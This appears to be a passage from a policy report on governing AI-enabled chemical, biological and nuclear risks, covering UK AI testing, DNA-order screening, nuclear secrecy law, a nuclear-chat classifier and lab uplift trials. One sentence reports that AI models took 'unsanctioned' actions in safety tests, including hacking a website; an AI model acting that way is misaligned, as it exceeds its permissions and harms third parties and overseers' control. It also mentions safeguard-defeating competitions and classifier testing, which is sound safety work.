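In September 2026 AISI briefly lost access to some of the models it wanted to test. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that only a group of American organisations could use it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

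Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

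The Trump administration soon reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, the British government said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, as WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported.

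The interruption was short, but it showed that AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. A British law might not have solved this problem. If Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, American companies could still obey the White House and delay their British launch. Such a law might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. A law would be more useful against a company that wanted British customers but preferred not to have its models tested.

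### The case for and against voluntary testing

Because Britain's approach is voluntary, AISI could begin testing without waiting for Parliament to define which models a law should cover, and it can change its tests whenever the technology changes. The EU took more than five years to go from first proposing the AI Act to having enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

Voluntary testing may also encourage companies to share more, since they might be more willing to discuss a weakness with scientists who cannot fine them than with a regulator. De Zoete says AISI's "trusted relationships" enabled it to test models that represent major advances.

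The main argument against relying on trust is that a company can withhold a model when testing would be inconvenient, and the models it withholds may be the ones that most need outside scrutiny. A company can also ignore the testers' findings. The arrangement seems to do little to check specialised biological design tools, because AISI's closest relationships are with the large AI companies.

AISI has publicly embarrassed companies that did not have to give it access. In August 2026 it reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "unsanctioned" actions during safety tests, including hacking a website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Critics might worry that AISI will go easy on companies to keep its access, and this report is some evidence against that. But outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has softened or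 withheld other findings.

Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test companies' models and leave its scientists to work with the companies much as they do now. This need not destroy the trust that AISI has built. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory third-party testing, including for the risk of biological weapons. A power to block releases would be harder to design without an agreed limit on acceptable risk.

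### The promised AI bill

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new Labour government said in that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans, that it would seek to legislate. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill to do this.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. He closed the government's technology department but promoted Narayan, the AI minister, to the Cabinet. By October the government was presenting itself as a leader in AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

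In his speech of 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has plenty of inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

On the same day, the Chinese news portal Sina carried a report that ministers planned to make leading AI companies submit safety reports and accept monitoring. The government was more tentative in its own announcement, saying it would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords.

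Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told IT Pro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She said any duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, not on the companies whose AI caused the incidents. This would be a serious limitation for weapons, because a chatbot that helped someone plan an attack might never affect an essential service.

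At the end of November Burnham went further in describing the danger. Before he appeared in front of a committee of MPs, he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed an international agreement to be called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for it:

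- People must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must be used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The third principle could eventually give AISI or similar bodies firmer rights to test models. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. He hopes leaders will sign the compact at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, his timetable could change dramatically. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

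### The 2024 guidance on DNA orders

Britain's other main measure deals with turning designs into physical material. On 8 October 2024 the technology department, DSIT, published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The guidance applies to anyone in the UK who supplies, orders or uses synthetic DNA or RNA, and to companies that make or resell benchtop synthesizers. It puts no duties on AI developers, although it mentions AI as one of the technologies that may increase the risk.

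Suppliers should establish who each customer is and what they want the material for. They should also ask for at least one more piece of evidence, such as a publication record, a VAT number or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. A VAT number helps show that a business exists, but not that it has a good reason to order a toxin gene. Suppliers should ask regular customers to update their details at least every 18 months.

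Suppliers should also screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. If they find a sequence of concern, they should tell the customer and check that the order is legitimate. If they still have doubts, they should refuse the order and contact the Metropolitan Police. The guidance encourages suppliers to consider a customer's shorter sequences together, in case they could form something dangerous. It also invites researchers to find ways of detecting orders split among several suppliers.

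Customers should volunteer information when they knowingly order a sequence of concern, and keep records of these orders for at least three years. They should also record any transfer of the material to someone else, because a supplier's checks are of limited use if the first customer can pass the DNA to a stranger.

The guidance's recommendations for benchtop synthesizer manufacturers are much the same as those in the second stage of the American framework. Manufacturers should check buyers, track transfers of machines, and build machines that identify the user and screen each sequence. DSIT also warns them not to store an unencrypted database of dangerous sequences on a machine, since a user might extract it.

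The table compares the guidance with the American framework of the same year.

| | UK guidance, October 2024 | US framework, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | All suppliers, users and machine makers operating in the UK | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers |
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of funding |
| Screening window | 50 nucleotides at once | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 |
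| Screening by benchtop machines | Recommended at once | Required from October 2026 |
| Proof of compliance | Suppliers should say on their website that they screen | Suppliers must sign a declaration |
| Suspicious orders | Metropolitan Police | FBI |
| Records | 3 years | 3 years |

The British guidance was technically stricter than the US federal framework and broader in scope, since it covered private companies that could have fallen outside the framework had they been in the United States. But British suppliers faced no direct consequence for ignoring the guidance, while American universities that ignored the framework risked their funding. The gap in enforcement widened in November 2026, when the United States adopted supplier certification and penalties for federally funded institutions.

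Some British laws do apply to customers. Anyone who wants to keep or use certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, or DNA that encodes a listed toxin, must notify the Home Office first. Breaking the rules is punishable by up to five years in prison. Under the guidance, a supplier should ask for proof of notification before providing such DNA, but the binding duty to notify falls on the customer.

This law could be harder to apply to AI-designed sequences, because it refers to DNA "coding for the toxin" and a court might have to decide whether a heavily redesigned protein is still the same toxin. The guidance has a similar weakness, since it defines sequences of concern mainly by their closest match to a regulated agent. However, suppliers may use a different method if they consider it better, so they can adopt tools that screen by function without waiting for new guidance.

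### The costs and benefits of screening

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the British think tank that worked on the index of biological tools, has long argued for a gradual move towards compulsory screening. It ran a workshop for DSIT in October 2023 and afterwards recommended four steps, which Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, summarise:

1. Publish guidance on screening customers and sequences.
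2. Provide shared resources, such as databases of dangerous sequences and suspicious orders.
3. Develop performance standards and tests to identify the best methods.
4. Make screening a legal requirement, with financial incentives to help companies comply.

The government took the first step a year later. Agreeing on standards before passing a law is sensible, because otherwise the law might only require companies to own screening software, however poor. But careless suppliers can carry on as before while officials develop the standards.

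In December 2025 CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in the UK. *Competitive compliance*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that a UK-focused analysis, almost certainly this one, found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. This estimate is very uncertain, like RAND Europe's figures for the EU, but benefits a third as large would still slightly exceed the costs.

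RAND Europe's estimate for compulsory screening across the EU was higher, at €6 for every €1. The two studies may have counted different things, so the gap does not necessarily mean either is wrong. A country acting alone would also probably gain less for its money than a large group would, because an attacker could more easily order from abroad.

A member of the House of Lords asked in January 2026 what the government thought of CLTR's analysis. Vallance (2026) replied in *Genetics*, a written ministerial answer of 11 February, that DSIT had invited CLTR to present its findings to officials and members of an advisory panel. He agreed that synthetic DNA and RNA were central to the biotechnology industry, and said DSIT was monitoring how many organisations followed the voluntary guidance and how well it worked. He did not say whether the government accepted CLTR's figures or would make screening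 compulsory.

### Plans for compulsory screening

The government said in its July 2026 progress report that it had surveyed how widely organisations were following the guidance, but it gave no figures. It said it would decide within 12 months whether to make the guidance legally binding. It also planned to examine options for legislation on biological risks from AI "as soon as parliamentary time allows", a common phrase in British politics that sets no deadline.

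In an August article carried by The Straits Times, Bloomberg reported that ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to require gene synthesis companies to check their customers and report warning signs. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the discussions. A government spokesperson confirmed only that ministers were watching the risks and considering what more they might need to do.

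Ministers were also considering whether to limit how closely AI companies can work with academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data. Such limits would act earlier than screening, because they could affect what a model learns. The government had already published voluntary guidance on protecting British genomic data, and it plans to review whether to make that guidance law too.

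How much such limits would reduce the danger depends on which data they cover. Patients' genome records need protection for privacy, but they would probably be less useful for designing a virus than laboratory data on what makes viruses spread. Broad limits could also slow research on inherited diseases. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal to restrict only the most sensitive pathogen data would avoid much of this harm.

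The largest announcement since then came on 24 October, when the government said it would set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly as credits for using their models and computers. The lab is part of a £165 million programme described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

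The lab could reduce the harm from an attack, whether or not AI played a part, and from natural outbreaks. But it will not regulate AI models or DNA suppliers. It will also depend heavily on two companies whose products AISI tests, so it is important to keep the lab separate from AISI.

The decision on compulsory screening is due by July 2027. The previous government set this deadline in a progress report, which assigned the work to the technology department that Burnham has since closed.

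## What was done about chemical and nuclear design?

Governments added very few measures specifically for chemical or nuclear design. They tested general-purpose models for dangerous knowledge in both fields, but otherwise relied on laws that predate AI. Those laws are strict for nuclear weapons, covering both the design and the material, but much looser for chemicals. No common system exists for screening orders for custom molecules, and the main American programme for securing chemical sites lapsed in July 2023.

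### How CBRN measures came to focus on biology

The White House's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, names all four kinds of CBRN weapon in its definitions, but its interim reporting terms singled out biology in the test results they requested and in their lower compute threshold. The section on CBRN threats has "a particular focus on biological weapons". It calls for a study of biosecurity and a framework for DNA orders, but for nothing equivalent on chemicals or nuclear technology.

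This left a gap for AI models that design molecules. A developer would have had to report a model trained on chemical structures only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as for a leading chatbot. Training drug-discovery software probably took far fewer.

The main American measures of 2026, on laboratory research and DNA orders, also concern biology. AI companies similarly emphasize biology. The Congressional Research Service describes a policy framework that Anthropic proposed to governments in June 2026, which covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but not chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework covers all four CBRN categories, but its latest public competition offers up to $50,000 for defeating ChatGPT's safeguards on biology.

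### Is a nuclear design written by AI already secret?

The United States has long controlled information about nuclear weapon design. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts it in a category called Restricted Data. The Energy Department's rules, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define this as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing plutonium or enriched uranium and using them for energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved it to another category. The definition does not depend on who produced the data or how.

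Officials presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are secret, but that basic physics and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are not. A chatbot can therefore explain fission to a student without revealing secrets. A detailed and accurate weapon design written by a chatbot would probably count as secret, even if the model had learned only from public sources.

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson compare this with a 1979 case. The writer Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had published together, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication. The comparison is a good one because a language model also combines scattered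 public information, but the ruling does not bind other courts.

On this view, nuclear secrets are "born secret", meaning classified from the moment someone creates them. The Energy Department's procedure is less automatic. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private parties produced without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register without revealing the information. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is not Restricted Data until one of these officials classifies it. The government could reply that the same rules presume new information to be classified if it fits the definition. The law was not written for a system that can produce a new design for every customer, and the Secretary could hardly review each one.

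It is also unclear who would be liable. The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Software is not a "person" under the rules, but its developer and its user are. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's public warnings about CBRN risks could help show that it had reason to expect harm. This argument seems weak, because a general warning about future models does not show that the developer knew a particular answer was dangerous. Using warnings as evidence would also give companies a reason to withhold their test results.

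The Act's power to prevent disclosure may matter more than its criminal penalties. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law. Zhang and Henderson think that the weights of an open model might be Restricted Data if users could extract nuclear secrets from them. If a court agreed, the government could block the release, a power the 2023 order did not give it. With a closed model, the secret might be only in the answers, which the developer can filter. But the Act does not require developers to test their models, so officials would first have to find out that a model contained such information.

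Export controls cover some nuclear information that is not secret. A regulation known as Part 810 requires the Energy Department's authorisation for transfers of certain nuclear technology to other countries, including technology for enriching uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material. A developer might need permission if its model gave a foreign customer unpublished technical know-how. But Part 810 exempts publicly available information, and a developer could argue that its model had only rearranged public text. That argument failed for *The Progressive* under the rules on Restricted Data, but it might be stronger under Part 810.

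### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

An AI company cannot easily find out whether its model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct. Few of its staff will have access to Restricted Data, and people who do must not confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in published material, because even a comment could reveal classified information. The government therefore has to do much of the testing itself.

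Section 4.1(b) of the 2023 order gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan a set of tests for AI models and to start building them, as far as its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tests had to show whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. They also had to cover capabilities that models were expected to gain in the near future. The department also had to develop safeguards and consult AI companies and outside evaluators. The section treated the three fields more evenly than any other part of the order, but it did not require developers to submit their models for testing.

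The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began working with Anthropic in April 2024, before the 270 days were up. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment. That October, Biden's national security memorandum called for classified testing of this kind.

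After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The company announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, the same day Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

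Anthropic and the agency tested the classifier on invented prompts because Anthropic could not share its customers' conversations and the agency could not share all its secrets. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

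These are the company's own preliminary figures, and they are weaker evidence on false alarms than they appear. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the harmful share of the test set must have been about:

3.8 percent ÷ 5.2 percent ≈ 73 percent

If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent. Even a lower rate could cause many false alarms, because most people who ask about nuclear topics have innocent reasons. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

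The classifier produced some false alarms after Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic considers this evidence that the classifier works, but gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real use.

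Anthropic offered to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Developers are not required to build one, and a classifier is of little use for an open model.

### Why fissile material still matters most

A nuclear weapon cannot be built from a design alone, because it also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, made this point in 1976 after designing an atomic bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his work. Phillips thought his design showed that plutonium needed stronger safeguards, since almost any intelligent person could do what he had done.

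An AI system that matched Phillips would therefore remove only a fairly small obstacle. Producing the fissile material takes large, expensive plants, which governments and international inspectors watch for. AI might help a state run such a plant, but a small group would still have to steal or buy the material. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, need far less design work, so controlling the radioactive material matters even more.

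Governments have strictly controlled orders of uranium and plutonium for decades, which is in effect the nuclear equivalent of controlling DNA orders. This makes the lack of new rules on nuclear design tools easier to defend than the lack of rules on chemical design tools.

### Why nobody screens custom molecules like DNA

A company that wants a new molecule can hire a contract laboratory to make it. Urbina and colleagues warned in 2022, after their software proposed thousands of toxic molecules, that such laboratories faced few checks. Screening orders for custom chemicals would be harder than screening DNA orders. DNA suppliers all make the same kind of product, and a short string of letters fully describes each order. Custom chemicals vary enormously in structure, and a small change can make a harmless molecule poisonous or turn a poison into a medicine. Many useful drugs are also toxic,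 so software that flagged every toxic molecule would stop much ordinary research.

The main legal controls come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States, the United Kingdom and every EU member have joined. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including one newly invented by an AI system. Its routine checks are narrower and rely heavily on three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them, known as precursors. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare this and accept inspections. In Britain, anyone who wants to make or keep the most dangerous ones needs a licence.

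The lists change slowly. The treaty's members first added chemicals to them in 2019, a year after a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, and decades after Soviet scientists developed these agents. An AI-designed molecule could remain unlisted for just as long, although using it as a weapon would be illegal from the start.

Export controls are more flexible. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all require licences to export listed precursors, and they coordinate their lists through the Australia Group, an informal group of governments. All three can also require a licence for an unlisted chemical, which could include a new molecule, but only if the exporter knows that the buyer intends it for a chemical weapon or the government warns the exporter. These controls do not apply to ordinary sales within one country.

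The EU and the United Kingdom also restrict sales of certain precursors to the public and require sellers to report suspicious purchases. These rules mainly concern ingredients for homemade explosives, though British law also covers some poisons. Governments can therefore require chemical sellers to check their customers, but these rules are based on lists of known substances and would not identify a new design.

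### The lapse of the American site programme

From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required high-risk sites in the United States to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were to visit every two years. When the programme ended, CISA was checking about 500,000 people with access to these sites against the government's terrorist watchlist.

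In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, blocked the bill on 26 July. He objected that the rules duplicated the work of other agencies and favoured large companies that could afford compliance staff, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July.

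Security experts expected Congress to restore the programme that autumn. It had still not done so in November 2026, when CBRNE Central published *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources* confirms that the agency can no longer require sites to report their chemicals, inspect the sites or enforce their security plans.

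CISA offers free voluntary help through its ChemLock programme, but it has cut back many of the services. GAO found that the staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have their workers checked against the watchlist, but CISA disagreed.

Restoring CFATS would do little about AI-designed molecules. The programme covered about 300 listed chemicals, and only at sites that held large quantities, so a contract laboratory making a small amount of something new would probably not have been covered. It did make dangerous chemicals harder to steal, which would matter if an AI system helped someone plan an attack with a well-known poison. Such an attack seems more likely than one with a new nerve agent, since the attacker would not have to find out whether an untested molecule worked.

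The EU's Seveso directive and similar British regulations require sites with large amounts of dangerous substances to prevent major accidents. Some of these precautions may also hinder an attacker, but the rules do not regulate who acquires a chemical or why.

### What the new AI measures add for chemistry

The 2023 order addressed chemistry mainly through the testing under section 4.1(b). The Homeland Security report and the AI Safety Institute's request for information also covered chemistry, but none of the three required developers of molecule-design software to do anything.

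The EU code of practice does the most to address chemical design, because its CBRN assessment includes chemical weapons and supports a binding duty in the AI Act. But a program that only proposes molecules is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model, for the same reasons as a protein design tool. The European Biotech Act's proposed rules on DNA orders would not fill this gap.

Britain's AI Security Institute includes chemistry in its voluntary tests. The findings may be particularly useful for chemistry, because a model could help with practical problems that existing lists don't address.

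A bill before the US Senate, S. 3952, would do a little more. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would direct NIST to develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and it includes a proposal to guard against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological and radiological threats. Better tests would help, but they would not create a check on custom chemical orders.

### Greater harm or an easier place to intervene?

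Governments may have focused on biology because biological weapons could cause the most harm. A chemical weapon affects people who come into contact with it, so the damage depends largely on how much the attacker can make and spread. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. A contagious pathogen could kill far more from a small initial release. A nuclear weapon could also kill far more, but a small group would struggle to get the fissile material.

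The potential harm explains quite well why the order requested test results on biological weapons alone. Convenience cannot explain it, because it would be about as easy to ask a chatbot difficult questions about chemistry as about biology.

Potential harm does not explain the rules on DNA orders nearly as well. If governments had put the strictest rules on the most dangerous technology, they would have done more about biological design tools, most of which remain unregulated. They concentrated on DNA suppliers, who already had screening software, a trade association and government guidelines. The 2023 order directed officials to build on existing guidance. Chemicals had no comparable system, and creating one would have taken years of work with a much more varied industry.

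Both explanations are therefore partly right, but for different measures. Concern about a pandemic led governments to test AI models mainly for biological risks, and they could also strengthen existing DNA screening. Chemical weapons raised no similar concern, and there was no similar screening system to build on. Their lower potential for mass death justifies spending less on preventing them, but it doesn't justify leaving contract laboratories with so few checks.

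A chemical screening system could start with orders for molecules closely related to known weapons, where false alarms would be fewest. Suppliers would still have to agree on which structures to flag and how to verify a customer's reasons for ordering them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA began working on similar questions before 2010, more than a decade before governments wanted to use the answers in AI policy.

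## Is it better to control the model or the making of the weapon?

For biological weapons, checking DNA orders is probably the better place to start, because it works whichever AI model produced a design and leaves researchers free to build and share models. Governments also need controls on models, mainly because nobody systematically checks orders for custom molecules in chemistry, and because people can get advice from a model on growing or releasing an agent without ordering anything.

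The case for each approach depends on different evidence. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile if most would-be attackers have to buy DNA and suppliers can recognise the dangerous orders, however much AI helps the attackers. Controls on models burden developers and everyone who uses AI for research, so the case for them depends on whether models add much to what a person could already do, and whether the controls can withstand people who try to get around them.

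### The case for checking orders

A design is harmless until somebody makes it, so ChinaTalk describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and the ability to make an agent. Most large suppliers already screen their orders, so a law requiring screening would mostly affect the rest. Most researchers would lose little if a supplier took longer over a flagged order, because ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years.

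An open letter of 4 June 2026 put this case to Congress (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The signatories asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the machines that make them, and to require suppliers to keep records. The foundation, a think tank, helped to organise the letter.

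Besides Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the signatories included the heads of AI at Microsoft and Meta and executives from the DNA manufacturers Twist and Ansa. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design, also signed, as did Kevin Esvelt, Drew Endy, Jonas Sandbrink and Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI, and his signature fits the letter's argument that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The signatories called the evidence on today's danger "genuinely mixed", but thought AI might well weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from acquiring biological weapons.

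Screening can miss a pathogen assembled from orders that each look harmless. The requested records would let investigators later trace the pieces back to the buyer. The signatories also expected people who knew this to be less likely to attempt an attack.

The letter shows that people who disagree about AI can agree on screening, but their agreement is not evidence of how well screening works. The letter contained no requests to AI developers, but its signers could still support controls on models, and Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of them in the same month.

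### Where order checks fall short

Screening software may miss a dangerous protein that is unlike anything in its databases. The supplier then has to rely mainly on what it knows about the customer to check the order.

Suppliers are not especially good at judging customers. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped write the 2010 American guidance, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that officials wanted to know what people were ordering and why. They made good progress on the sequences but much less on intent. He now thinks the group needed people who understood logistics and relationships between customers and vendors, as well as biologists and security officials.

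An attacker can also try several suppliers. Suppose that each supplier catches 95 percent of dangerous orders, and that their checks are independent. Someone who placed the same order with five suppliers would have about a 23 percent chance of getting it from at least one:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

But at least one of the five suppliers would almost certainly refuse, which could lead to a call to the police. Screening therefore works much better if suppliers report the orders they refuse. In practice, though, the checks are not independent, because suppliers may use the same software and miss the same sequence.

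An American screening law would still leave customers free to order DNA from a less careful supplier abroad, if they could get the package into the country. ChinaTalk argues that China could be persuaded to adopt screening too, since it also wants to avoid another pandemic and neither side gives up a military advantage by checking DNA orders. Each country could start screening without first having a way to verify what the other was doing. An agreement to hold back AI models would be much harder to reach, because a country that complied could fall behind one that cheated.

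### How much do language models help a beginner?

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally restrict their answers, so the trial measured their underlying capability.

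The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the participants with AI models did (5.2 percent), as did five of those with only the internet (6.6 percent).

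This small difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial could not rule out a fairly large benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the group with AI, 69 percent of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55 percent of the others. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Since they designed that analysis after seeing the low success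 rates, it is weaker evidence than the main result. Together, these results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help and probably did not make them several times as likely to succeed.

Experts had expected a much larger effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, what the trial would find. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without a model and 27 percent with one. This is a good reason to be careful with expert opinion on uplift, including the opinions behind some government measures.

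Unlike real attackers, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and their DNA task was simpler than most real ones. But they could not ask another person for help, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the research group METR (2026), recommended running such trials every six months, because a long study cannot keep up with commercial model releases. He also wanted work to begin on designing trials of how much AI helps experts, which would be much harder to run.

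### Why the models did not help more

If beginners failed because they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. They went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models from the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory.

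The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, and 12 of them made the correct DNA, which implied a 21 percent success rate at the laboratory stage. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the laboratory success rate may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29). The models had often given bad advice on a problem that required no manual skill.

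Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. But the 41 percent figure probably makes the laboratory work look easier than it was, because people who chose the right pieces may already have been more capable. Better answers to old questions also do not show how many beginners would succeed by using them.

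The newest models still make serious mistakes in planning this kind of work. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models design experiments to copy and join DNA, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall. On 50 tasks that required a full laboratory protocol, it passed 27 percent of the time, but it solved 36 of them at least once when given ten attempts at each. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already understood the experiment could see the mistakes. This suggests a model may help a trained biologist, who can pick out the good answer, much more than it helps a beginner.

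Tests on a computer gave more worrying results than the trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as beginners with only the internet. Britain's AISI found that access to a model made beginners almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. These tests measured planning, and the gap between their results and the trial's shows how much can go wrong when beginners carry out a good plan in the lab.

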